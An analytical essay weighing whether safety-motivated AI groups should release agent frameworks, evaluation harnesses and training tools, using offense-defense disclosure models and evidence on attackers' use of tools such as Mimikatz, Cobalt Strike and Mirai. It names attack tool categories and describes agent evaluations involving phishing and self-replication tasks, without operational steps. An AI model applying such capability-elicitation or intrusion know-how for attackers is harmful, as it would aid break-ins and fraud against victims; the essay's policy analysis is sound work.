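# Should safety-motivated organizations release general-purpose AI engineering tools?

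## What the question is about

General-purpose AI engineering tools are programs for building, running, testing or inspecting AI systems, with no single intended use. Some come from safety-motivated organizations, whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI. These organizations need the software for their own research, and many then publish the code as open source, so anyone can download, change and run it. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether they should. A program that lets a university group check a safety result can also save time for a company racing to build stronger AI, or for someone breaking into computers.

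Suppose a small research group wants to know how much a language model can do when nobody corrects it. A model on its own only produces text, so the group's engineers write an agent framework, software that lets the model plan, call other programs and work through a task in many steps. After a year of tinkering, the framework works better than any they can find in public. The group is about to publish its experiments and must decide whether to release the code too. Releasing it would let other researchers repeat the work and catch mistakes, where otherwise they would have to trust the results or rebuild the framework themselves. The group could also publish its test tasks but not the agent, or send the code to a few people it knows.

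ARC Evals, a team that tested language models for dangerous abilities, faced roughly this choice in 2023. It published results for agents on 12 tasks, from a Wikipedia search to a phishing campaign, but left out the details of how it built the agents. Paul Christiano, who had encouraged the project, thought the team should eventually share much more. He wrote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that this should include even small improvements in agent design when they are hard to separate from the results.

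Withholding the details may not have protected much. For *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* (2023), the programmer Thomas Broadley wrote a similar agent and ran it on a laptop. It completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed and also set up a Bitcoin wallet, though it got less far than one of them at installing a language model on a rented server. Broadley was torn about releasing the code because he thought better software around a model speeds up capabilities work as much as safety work, but also that any programmer could easily write the same thing. His agent was simple, so the example is little evidence about a framework that took a team a year to build. ARC Evals, now called METR, now offers its own software for running agents as open source.

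### What the tools do

An agent framework runs a model in a loop. The model receives a task and chooses a next step by calling a function that the framework offers, such as one that runs a command or clicks a link in a browser. The framework carries out the call, adds the result to the text the model can see, and runs the model again. Broadley's version let a person approve, block or edit each command before it ran. Commercial developers build coding assistants on such frameworks, researchers use them to find out what a model can do, and attackers can use them to move through a computer network.

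An evaluation harness runs a model through tests and scores the results. This is a small job for multiple-choice questions, but to test agents the harness has to set up a sealed-off computer (a sandbox) for each attempt, manage thousands of attempts, and keep records that a person can read afterwards. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, had run tens of thousands of samples on a private harness before it switched to Inspect, the open-source harness of the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo explains that it gave up some control over design and expected to wait longer for new features, but no longer had to build sandboxes alone and could share tests with partners without rewriting them. Most of that benefit is saved labour, which a public tool provides to anyone who uses it.

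In practice, the kinds overlap. METR's *Vivaria* is a tool for evaluations and also for "agent elicitation", which means improving the agent around a model to get the model's best performance. Its listed features include a quick cycle of running an agent on a task, spotting a problem, changing the agent and running it again, which an engineer at a startup would also want. METR now recommends Inspect for new projects, and noted in a 2024 comparison of the two that Inspect also lets users configure agents with tools and long chains of calls to a model. So a group that publishes its harness but holds back its agent framework may still be publishing a fair part of the framework.

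A training library is code that uses data and computing power to create a model or change an existing one. It feeds in examples, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers and spreads the work over many chips. Anyone who trains models needs one. Large companies often write their own, while universities, startups and hobbyists rely on public ones.

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a harness that joins several of these functions. Claude works on one failure at a time, such as deception. It searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a model with it, tests the result and starts again. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score. Six experienced researchers averaged 20%, but they had no chance to revise their attempts. Anthropic published the harness so that others could align their own models with it. The company's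 version rejects any method that lowers a model's general abilities, but somebody could presumably rewrite it to look for methods that raise them.

An interpretability tool is software for finding out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Typically it records the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and lets a researcher alter them and see how the output changes. Safety teams and academic groups are the main users, but the tools can easily be used for training too. To reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude altered a model's activations while the model was writing, which produced cleaner examples to train it on.

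### Tools, weights, papers and flaws

Much of the public argument about openness in AI concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove any refusals its maker built in. Agent frameworks and training libraries contain no model. An agent framework does nothing until someone connects a model to it. It then extends what that model can do, and will probably do the same for next year's model.

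According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), people who download a model's weights can use the model but cannot improve on it. The essay treats this as less frightening than the earlier expectation that AI would depend mainly on algorithms, which could leak. Tools are closer to the leaked algorithm, because many of them are made for improving models. But they are a small part of what it takes to build a leading model, which also needs enormous computing power. The essay reports that most AI safety organizations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights. A group's stance on weights, if it has one, is therefore a poor guide to what it should do with its own code.

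A paper describes an idea, but readers still have to implement it. Broadley found that this takes little work for a simple agent. It takes much more for a library that trains a model reliably across thousands of chips, because the code includes small fixes that no one writes up.

Publishing a software flaw also differs from releasing an agent framework, because a flaw is specific to one product. Once the maker has fixed it and the owners have installed the fix, knowing about it is worth very little to an attacker. There is no equivalent fix that would stop people from using a released agent framework.

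### Misuse and capability spillover

People who object to a release are usually worried about either misuse or capability spillover, and they often switch between the two. Misuse means that attackers use the tool to hurt people. Capability spillover means that developers adopt work meant for safety and AI in general becomes more capable sooner, which can happen without anyone breaking a law or wishing anyone harm.

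*(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* shows how far apart concerns about misuse and spillover can be. It is a forum post about software that helps a person read and write with a language model. The writer cares only about existential risk and dismisses misuse in a couple of lines, saying that a user hacking somebody with the app is no objection and might even alert people to unknown dangers. A hospital's security officer, who has to take hacking seriously, would find this baffling. The long exchange under the post is about spillover. The writer had argued that a better writing tool favours alignment because alignment work is mostly reading and writing, while capabilities work is mostly coding. A commenter replied that such tools would still help the people building dangerous AI more than the people trying to prevent it. By the end, the writer's view had shifted somewhat, to holding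 that a tool should favour alignment work overwhelmingly before anyone releases it.

Different people cause misuse and spillover, and different records would reveal them, so evidence about one does not settle the other. To judge misuse, one looks at incident reports, at what attackers could already do, and at how fast their targets can protect themselves. Judging spillover requires knowing whether AI developers adopted the tool and what they would have built without it. For example, a library that cuts the cost of training by a tenth would slightly speed up every developer who adopts it, but there would be no victims and no incident reports. A program that sends convincing phishing emails with a two-year-old model would take money from its victims without advancing AI research.

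People also disagree more about whether spillover is bad than about whether misuse is. Proof that a release had sped up AI would not settle whether it did harm, while proof that it had armed criminals would come much closer. Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents are good for safety on balance, partly because an agent works in steps that people can read. He also worried that neglecting agents would leave easy improvements that someone could make all at once when funding arrived. *Opinions on whether it’s positive/negative to build tools like Cursor / Codebuff / Replit?*, a forum question about coding assistants, lists the related argument that good agent software shows a company sooner that its model has become capable enough to need stricter safeguards. It also lists the reply that there are always reasons to advance capabilities and that the bar should be high.

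The harms also differ in how much warning they give. The Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that criminal use of open models will be visible, and that governments will react hard after the first serious case. It predicts no such warning from a superintelligent AI preparing to take control. If that is right, a publisher could release a little and watch for misuse, but would learn too late whether the release had hastened that kind of AI.

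### Who counts as safety-motivated

METR describes itself as a research nonprofit that assesses whether cutting-edge AI could pose catastrophic risks to society, and the institute behind Inspect is part of a government. Both are easy to classify as safety-motivated, but companies with a safety mission are harder to classify because they sell the technology they warn about.

Anthropic is the company people argue over most. Its chief executive, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, said it was built on the principle that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping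 human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses safety branding to win over investors and employees while weakening its pledges. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported the Center's more specific claims that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026 and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

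The signers agree on little else. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible; and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. These three would probably give our research group different advice about its code.

Anthropic had defended its record two months earlier, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and the company pointed to its testing of models for dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

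Defining safety-motivated organizations by their stated purpose includes Anthropic, since the signers themselves complain that it presents itself as a safety company. Including an organization does not mean endorsing its claim. Whether the signers or the company are right hardly matters for the effects of a release, because the code works the same way whoever published it. The dispute does affect how far to trust a publisher's own estimate of benefits and harms. A company that wins customers when its tools become standard has a reason to overstate the benefits and understate the harms. Nonprofits have a weaker incentive to do the same, because a widely used tool brings reputation and grants.

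### The comparison with computer security

Arguments about releasing AI tools borrow many ideas and terms from computer security. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to break into a system. A patch is the maker's repair for the flaw, and it protects a system only after the system's owner installs it. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes after a set delay, so that a patch is ready by the time attackers learn of the flaw. A group with a new agent framework has no equivalent of the maker to warn, because an attacker could use the framework against anyone.

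Penetration testing is breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. Security teams use penetration testing software to probe their own defences before attackers do, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). Testers need attacks that really work, so a good testing tool is also useful to attackers. Releasing a tool's code publicly is very hard to undo because others can make forks, which are independent copies that they can keep developing. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reported that ARTEX, an open-source AI hacking framework, kept spreading through forks and archived copies after its developer had removed the original.

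People make this comparison with computer security because no other field has so long a record of well-meaning people publishing dangerous tools. For about three decades, security researchers have released working attack software because they believed it would help defenders more than attackers, and critics have disagreed. Enough has happened since to check some of these claims. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe drew on the same history for their framework of who gains when AI researchers publish. We can learn about misuse from this record but almost nothing about spillover, because a published exploit did not make computers in general more powerful, and so security researchers had no reason to track that kind of effect.

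## A model of who gains from a release

When someone publishes an attack program, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Whether publishing it did harm therefore depends not only on whether attackers used it, but also on what they would have used instead and what defenders did with it. Scholars had worked on this comparison for years before anyone applied it to AI.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) addresses a disagreement between experts. Programmers often say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system gets safer when outsiders can inspect it for faults. Military and intelligence experts think secrecy is essential. Swire, a legal scholar, proposed that each group was right about its own cases, and sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

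| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The sailing date of a troop ship belongs in the military cell because an enemy can act on it and hardly anyone else can. An agent framework that works better than any public one probably belongs under information sharing, where both sides gain a lot and someone has to estimate which gains more.

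Swire also explained why secrecy protects computers less well than it protects military bases. A hidden defence works best the first time somebody attacks it. Hackers can easily attack a firewall or a mass-market program again and again and learn from each attempt, so they are likely to find out what its maker was hiding.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should publish information that terrorists might use. They distinguished facts about a known weak point, such as where a plant stores hazardous chemicals, from general information that either side could analyse to find new ones. Publishing general information speeds up both sides' searches, and does more good than harm if the government and the public find and repair weaknesses faster than terrorists find them. In one of their examples, outside researchers used public data on fingerprint readers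 to show that a terrorist could get past a US border check by presenting poor-quality prints. The remedy was to scan more fingers of anyone whose prints were poor, and the border programme was adopting a version of it.

AI engineering tools resemble general information, since either side can use them to look for weaknesses nobody knows about yet. But Shapiro and Siegel were optimistic about publishing partly because most terrorist groups are small and do little research. Hackers include state agencies that do a lot of research, so I am less optimistic about releasing these tools.

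### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe applied the question to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), written the year OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. They thought AI researchers had borrowed concepts and conclusions from computer security without checking whether the conclusions still held. To check, they listed the factors that decide whether a publication is more useful to attackers or defenders.

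For attackers, the model starts with counterfactual possession, which means having the knowledge or tool even without the release. Attackers may discover a technique independently or get it from each other. If the research group from the earlier example publishes its agent framework, a state hacking agency with its own programmers may gain nothing because it already has something as good. A small gang that buys stolen passwords and has never written such software could gain a lot.

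The gang also has to be able to use what it downloads. Absorption capacity is a person or group's ability to understand a released item and put it to use, and it depends on the release as well as the reader. It depends partly on sufficiency, or how much of what an attacker needs is in the release. An agent framework does not include a language model, a list of victims or a way to collect a ransom. Absorption capacity also depends on transferability, or how well the knowledge survives being written down. Laboratory skills often transfer poorly because people learn them by practising next to someone who already has them. Code transfers unusually well because the computer performs steps that its user may not understand.

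Defenders differ in the same two respects. A large security company may have built its own agent framework, and a village school would not know what to do with one. Defenders also face a problem that attackers do not, because understanding a danger does not stop it. Someone has to find a remedy, so it matters how many capable people will start looking once the work is public, and whether they have the money and time. An effective remedy also has to exist. Some weaknesses are mistakes that a programmer can correct in an afternoon, while others follow from how a system works and will last as long as people use it. Finally, the remedy has to reach everyone at risk, and the cost of distributing it can be close to zero or enormous.

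Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the actors who can use a release but could not have produced it. Only these actors gain a new ability, because everyone else either lacks the skill or equipment to use the release or could have made it themselves. A publisher should therefore worry about how many attackers are in the zone and how much harm they could do.

What a group publishes determines where the zone lies. An insight, such as a paper describing a better way to train agents, helps only readers who can implement it, so the zone contains fairly skilled people who had not thought of the idea. Publishing the code extends the zone to less skilled people, though they may still need data and computing power to use it. Publishing the weights extends it to almost anyone who can run a program, and also to some very skilled people who could have written the training code but could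 not have paid for the training.

An agent framework's zone depends mostly on how good the framework is. Broadley's simple agent had a narrow zone, if he was right that any programmer could easily write the same thing. A framework that took a team a year to build has a wider zone, because it is nearly as easy to install as Broadley's and far harder to write. Coding assistants probably shift both edges of the zone, since they help beginners install software and middling programmers write their own.

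### Putting numbers on it

A formula makes it easier to see how these factors combine. The one below is not Shevlane and Dafoe's. It is a simplification of their framework, made for this discussion:

New harm = old harm × (1 + g) × (1 − f)

Here g is the proportional rise in attacks after the release, and f is the share of attacks that defenders newly prevent:

g = (1 − qA) · aA

f = (1 − qD) · aD · e · r

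| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| qA | Share of attackers who would have the tool anyway | 0.8 |
| aA | Share of the other attackers who can use it | 0.5 |
| qD | Share of defenders who would have it anyway | 0.5 |
| aD | Share of the other defenders who can use it | 0.6 |
| e | Share of attacks that the resulting fix stops | 0.9 or 0.3 |
| r | Uptake: share of those defenders' systems that get the fix | 0.5 |

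The formula for g assumes that each newly equipped attacker doubles its attacks. With these numbers, 20% of attackers lack the tool and half of those can use it, so the release equips 10% of attackers and attacks rise by 10%. Half of defenders lack the tool and 60% of those can use it, so the release equips 30% of defenders. Half of their systems get the fix, so it protects 15% of all systems.

If the fix stops 90% of attacks, f is 0.135 and harm is 1.1 × 0.865 times its previous level, a fall of about 5%. If the fix stops only 30%, f is 0.045 and harm rises by about 5%. Whether the same release reduces or increases harm therefore depends on how effective a fix defenders can find.

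Harm stays the same when f = g/(1 + g). In the example, f would have to be about 0.09, which requires a fix that stops roughly 61% of attacks. The required f is slightly smaller than g because the fix also stops some of the additional attacks the release causes.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each newly equipped attacker doubles its attacks. If each tripled them instead, g would be 0.2, and defenders would have to prevent about 17% of attacks to break even. They could not, because even a perfect fix reaches only 15% of systems. The result is just as sensitive to qA. If only 40% of attackers would have had the tool anyway, g would be 0.3 and the release would do harm however good the fix. A group whose framework is much better than the public ones therefore has a weaker security case for release than a group with an ordinary one.

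The formula also has defects that no choice of numbers can fix. It counts only people who already attack, so it misses anyone whom the tool turns into an attacker. It ignores timing, although attackers may start on the first day while owners take months to install a patch. It assumes that a prevented attack does not happen elsewhere, but Shapiro and Siegel pointed out that protecting one target can send attackers to another. These three defects make releases look better than they are. The formula also leaves out every benefit to defenders except a fix, such as faster detection of a break-in, which makes releases look worse than they are.

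Averages also hide differences between attackers. If the 80% of attackers who have the tool anyway are the skilled ones who do most of the damage, the newcomers may add many attacks but little harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore models separate scenarios, each with its own type of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware against a small business. It estimates the risk in each scenario twice, first as if attackers got no significant help from AI and then as if they all used it fully. It does this using a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each step depends on the others. This is a much better way to get an actual number than the formula above, but it requires far more data.

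### Why software flaws are a favourable case

The usual argument for publishing software flaws is strong on nearly every factor. Attackers often find the same flaws themselves, so qA is high. A patch can usually remove the flaw completely, so e is close to 1. The maker can send the patch to every customer over the internet for almost nothing. The argument is weakest on r, because measured uptake of patches is often slow.

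Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with fields where the factors look worse. If someone publishes a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary room key, a better lock may exist, but somebody has to buy it and fit it to every door in every building with the old kind. A biology paper that explains how to make a virus more dangerous may also help people develop a vaccine, but a vaccine takes time to develop and has to reach an enormous number of people. Cheap drones are similarly hard to defend against, since no update protects a crowd from one. There is almost no remedy for nuclear weapons, and a working design would do little to help people defend the public.

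These fields can have one advantage, a very low aA, because a bomb design is far from sufficient without uranium or plutonium and much of the skill in handling viruses transfers poorly. But when e and r are also near zero, publication has almost no defensive benefit to offset even a small rise in attacks.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that AI researchers cannot assume disclosure favours defence, as it often does for software flaws. They thought researchers should look to several neighbouring fields for their policies rather than copy computer security. This seems right to me because AI misuse takes such different forms. When a program finds flaws in code, defenders can patch them, so a defender who runs it first gets much of the usual benefit. But a program that writes convincing letters to pensioners exploits their trust, which cannot be patched.

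A general-purpose tool could do either job, so it has no single value of e. If the research group releases its agent framework, banks may use it to find and repair holes in their systems, while swindlers use it to run conversations with hundreds of victims at once. The group would have to estimate the effects on hacking and fraud separately, and could easily find that they have opposite signs.

### If someone else will publish it anyway

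Shevlane and Dafoe argue that when publishers estimate counterfactual possession, they should count what attackers would discover for themselves but not what other researchers might publish. Otherwise each group could excuse its own release by saying that others would publish anyway, and all of them might publish something that each thought harmful.

The most influential work on open models appears to recommend the opposite. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. In their framework, an analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, and only then looks for evidence that open models make things worse. The analyst should also consider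 how easily new defences could follow and state any assumptions.

They tried this on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since they knew of no case where malicious users had succeeded with an open model, and since attackers already had good tools. That was in February 2024, well before the FBI warned about AI hacking frameworks such as ARTEX. They judged the risk from faked sexual images of real people to be considerable. People with some skill had been able to make such fakes with image editors for years, but someone who downloads a suitably trained open model needs very little skill. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, open image models had a very wide Goldilocks zone.

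Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found that six were incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports comparing open models with what is already cheap and accessible, but reports that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

Much of the conflict between the two approaches disappears once we separate what is already public from what somebody may publish later. If five good agent frameworks are free to download today, attackers have them, and Shevlane and Dafoe can accept that. Broadley's argument is also sound by their rule, because he was talking about what programmers could write for themselves. The two approaches would still disagree about a sixth framework that a rival group is expected to release next spring.

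*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, refer to comparing risk against a baseline that includes competitors. A company using this baseline might weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's conditions for doing so include announcing the change and staying more protective than the competitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for allowing such comparisons to justify deployment.

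According to Williams and colleagues, total misuse stays the same when a company lowers its safety standards to match a competitor's only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The same conditions apply to tools, and they look doubtful there too. An attacker may never have heard of an obscure agent framework on a hobbyist's page, but will hear of one that a well-known safety group announces with good documentation. Programmers also routinely combine open-source projects, so a second framework may contain a piece that the first one lacked.

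Small increases in risk can add up even when each release is accurately compared with the current level. If ten groups each release an improvement that raises attacks by 1% over the level at the time, each can truthfully call its own contribution tiny, but attacks end up more than 10% higher. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger for models and recommends that developers say whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or a world with the riskiest models already available. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still use inconsistent baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further for open weights and calls judging each release against the last "a slippery slope".

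*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) comes closest to Shevlane and Dafoe's argument. It supports using marginal risk to assess dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but warns that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors when they do so, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

I think the rule is right for groups that influence each other and too strict otherwise. Safety-motivated organizations are few and watch each other closely. If one holds back its agent framework, others may do the same, so an organization that publishes because it expects the others to publish makes that outcome more likely. A hobbyist or a company on another continent may not care what these organizations do. If such a company has announced a nearly identical framework for next month and the research group ignores this and holds back its own, the group would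 lose all the benefits of its release and delay the harm by only a month.

A publisher could therefore count everything already public and everything attackers could build alone, but count a future release only if it is coming soon and the publisher can't influence it. It should count that release for defenders as well as attackers, because if attackers will soon have the tool anyway, so will defenders, which raises qD along with qA. People who say "someone else will publish it" usually discount the harm but forget to discount the security benefit too.

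### What the model leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only misuse and protection against it, setting aside the other reasons for publishing research, which for most tools are the main ones. Their formula leaves out the labour that Apollo Research saved by switching to Inspect, because that saving prevents no attack. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own approach, which has no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk or to account for what is lost by not releasing. They add that it covers only known risks. So if the formula shows harm rising by 5%, a group might weigh that increase against the release's other benefits and reasonably publish anyway.

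The model also omits capability spillover. For the cost-cutting training library in the earlier example, g and f are both close to zero, since few criminals train models and few defenders would use it to stop an attack. Yet someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast would object to that library more than to most hacking tools.

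## How far attackers rely on released security tools

The formula for new harm used invented numbers, partly because hardly anyone has measured the real ones. Offensive security tools are programs that carry out or automate attacks, and people often write them for authorized testing. Both sides in the long dispute over these tools have argued mostly from personal experience. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, wrote in *VB2020* (2020) that very little evidence existed to support either side. That year, Litvak looked for published tools inside real malware.

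### The Intezer study

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the instructions that a computer runs. The same source produces different instructions under different compiler settings, so a search for one compiled version of a tool would miss many copies. In *The OST map* (2020), Litvak describes compiling each project in many ways, collecting the resulting code patterns and searching for them in a database of millions of malware samples. If a pattern turned up in a sample that security companies had already tied to a group, he could link that group to the tool.

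Scripts run without this kind of compiling, so for those he relied on security companies' existing reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) reported a total of 129 tools. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) listed 80 projects matched by code and 29 scripts, which add up to only 109.

Attackers took up some types of tool far more than others:

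| Type of tool | What it does for an attacker | Projects attackers used most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory injection | Runs code inside another program's memory, where it is harder to notice | ReflectiveDllInjection, MemoryModule |
| Remote access | Controls a computer from a distance | Empire, PowerSploit, Quasar |
| Lateral movement | Helps an intruder spread from one computer to the rest of a network | Mimikatz |
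| Permission bypass | Gets around the Windows prompt that asks before a program makes major changes | UACME; Win7Elevate among Asian groups |
| Credential stealing | Collects stored passwords | Few |

Litvak thought attackers ignored the published password stealers because criminals already sold each other better ones. Mimikatz also steals passwords, but he counted it under lateral movement, presumably because intruders use those passwords to reach more computers.

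Both state espionage groups and criminals used released tools. An earlier post, Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, found traces of the same memory injection library in the tools of the state espionage group DarkHotel, the criminal operation behind the TrickBot malware, the North Korean group Lazarus and two others. These groups have different employers and targets, but all of them used the library instead of writing their own injection code.

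Litvak sorted the users by skill. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that revealed the code's source. More capable groups, mainly criminals, understood the tools and adapted them to fit their own. The most capable, who often worked for governments, blended public code into private toolsets or used public frameworks sparingly.

His most useful finding for someone deciding whether to publish is that attackers rarely adopted tools that took deeper understanding to use, even when the tools were obviously powerful. Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of absorption capacity would predict this, but there are other possible explanations. Attackers who can handle a difficult tool may prefer to write their own, and some difficult tools may do things that few attackers need.

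Based on his results, Litvak advised authors to make their tools more complex to deter attackers. If they can't, he suggested scattering unusual values through the code so that defenders can recognize it. He gave the example of Mimikatz, which can create tickets, the digital passes that give a user access to services on a Windows network, with a default lifetime of ten years. Legitimate tickets rarely last that long, so a careless attacker who keeps the default is easy to spot.

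The advice to make tools complex is a poor fit for AI engineering tools. Apollo Research switched to Inspect to save labour, and a deliberately complex harness would save much less. Complexity also shuts out the least skilled defenders, who may need the most help. Coding assistants have probably also made complexity a weaker barrier to attackers than it was in 2020.

Odd values barely inconvenience legitimate users, but they help only if defenders can see them. Attackers compile a memory injection library into malware that ends up on the victim's computer. An agent framework usually stays on the attacker's machine, and the victim sees only the commands it sends. A publisher could try to leave a recognizable mark in those commands, which would catch lazy attackers until somebody published a fork without it.

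A more basic limit of the study is that Litvak measured only adoption. A match shows that a group used a library, but not that it would have carried out fewer attacks without it, since it might have written its own version in a week. His map also doesn't distinguish a group that used a tool once from one that used it every day. And he started from leading projects, so the typical released tool probably attracts fewer attackers than the ones he studied.

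Litvak was ambivalent, and told The Daily Swig that nobody had hard data on the benefits of such tools. He had the most doubts about remote access tools and frameworks for controlling many infected computers at once, because they come with everything an intruder needs for the next break-in.

### Metasploit, Mimikatz and Mirai

HD Moore, an American security researcher, started Metasploit in 2003. It collected exploits in a common format, so that penetration testers no longer had to hunt for each one and get it working. Attackers found this convenient too. In 2020 analysts at Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, counted more than 10,000 servers that attackers were using to control malware. According to *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, Metasploit accounted for 1,122 of them and Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testers, for 1,441, which together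 made up a quarter of the total.

Security companies responded by learning to recognize well-known tools. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* describes attackers who run public projects unmodified, and notes that they are more likely to get caught if the project is famous. Attackers can modify the code to avoid detection, but that takes the time and skill they were trying to save by using a public tool.

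Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, noticed that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form that anyone who controlled the machine could recover. Microsoft saw no urgent problem, since an attacker would have to break in first. In 2011 Delpy released Mimikatz, a tool that extracts these passwords, to show that the problem was serious because passwords taken from one compromised computer could open many others. Within months, intruders had reportedly used it against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites.

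In 2013 Microsoft then let Windows administrators switch off the recoverable copies, and later versions leave them off by default. Windows 10 added an option to keep login secrets in a walled-off part of the computer. These changes protect people against anyone who uses the same trick, including attackers who never needed Delpy's program, so there is a good case that the release helped defenders.

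Attackers still use Mimikatz fifteen years after its release. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report from Google's incident response company Mandiant, lists it among the tools the company's investigators found in ransomware cases in 2025. In one campaign, criminals who got into North American law firms and manufacturers used Mimikatz to steal passwords before locking the victims' files. Microsoft's remedy stopped only some of the attacks (in the formula, e was well below 1), and it reached only the computers whose owners had installed and configured it (r was also well below 1).

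Mirai was malware, not a security tool. It took over internet-connected cameras and home routers that still had their factory passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic. In September 2016 its author posted the source code on a hacking forum, apparently so that having a copy would no longer identify him as the author. Three weeks later, other people used a variant to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. Another variant disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers that November.

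The evidence that a release caused attacks is stronger here than for Metasploit, because the new attackers appeared within weeks and their malware was derived from the posted code. Even so, the source code of an older program for hijacking the same kinds of device was already circulating, and some of them might have used that instead. Fixes came slowly, because many of the devices had no practical way to receive an update and California's law against shared factory passwords took effect only in 2020, for newly made devices.

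### Public tools in recent break-ins

Incident response companies investigate break-ins for clients and publish yearly figures on what they find. According to their latest reports, attackers commonly use public tools, but the companies count different things, and their rankings vary a lot.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025, mostly at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Impacket, a free library for working with network protocols, was the most common tool, at 36%. This could mean 36% of cases or 36% of all the times an investigator recorded a tool. Use of Impacket rose 83% in a year, although a growing caseload may explain some of the increase.

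A public tool's requirements can also help defenders block it. Impacket needs the programming language Python, which most office computers don't, so Sophos advises companies to block Python wherever nobody needs it. That would stop Impacket in its usual form without anyone having to recognize it.

Mandiant, by contrast, reports a decline in Cobalt Strike, which had been the malware its investigators saw most often for five consecutive years. They found it in 28% of investigations in 2021 and only 2% in 2025. Meanwhile, AdaptixC2, a newer public framework for penetration testing, had reached 5% of ransomware cases. A publicly downloadable web shell, a simple program for running commands on a hacked web server, ranked just above Cobalt Strike.

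Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) ranks Cobalt Strike second among malware families in the samples that the company's service received in the first half of 2026, with 52,567 different files. Those files contained only 1,250 different sets of instructions for contacting a control server. The company thinks the gap probably comes from people submitting, repackaging and reusing much the same thing, so the file count alone is weak evidence that Cobalt Strike was thriving. Because file counts measure how much of a tool is in circulation, counting investigations comes closer to measuring how often it hurts somebody.

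Recorded Future also examined 215 software flaws that attackers exploited in the same six months. It could link 43 of them to particular programs that attackers used once inside. Offensive security tools appeared 26 times, second only to programs that steal data, at 29. The same group can be counted more than once, so 26 is not the number of groups that chose public tools. One campaign used the same six programs, including Cobalt Strike, after breaking in through any of thirteen flaws. A ransomware group called Storm-1175 used Mimikatz and Impacket after exploiting any of ten flaws. These two sets of attackers could therefore account for as many as 23 of the 43 flaws.

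Intruders also borrow software other than public hacking tools. In ransomware cases, Mandiant found commercial and legitimate tools much more often than malware. The two most common were RAR, which can compress stolen data, and nltest, a Windows utility that lists the computers in charge of a network. Millions of people use programs like these for good reasons, and nobody proposes withdrawing them.

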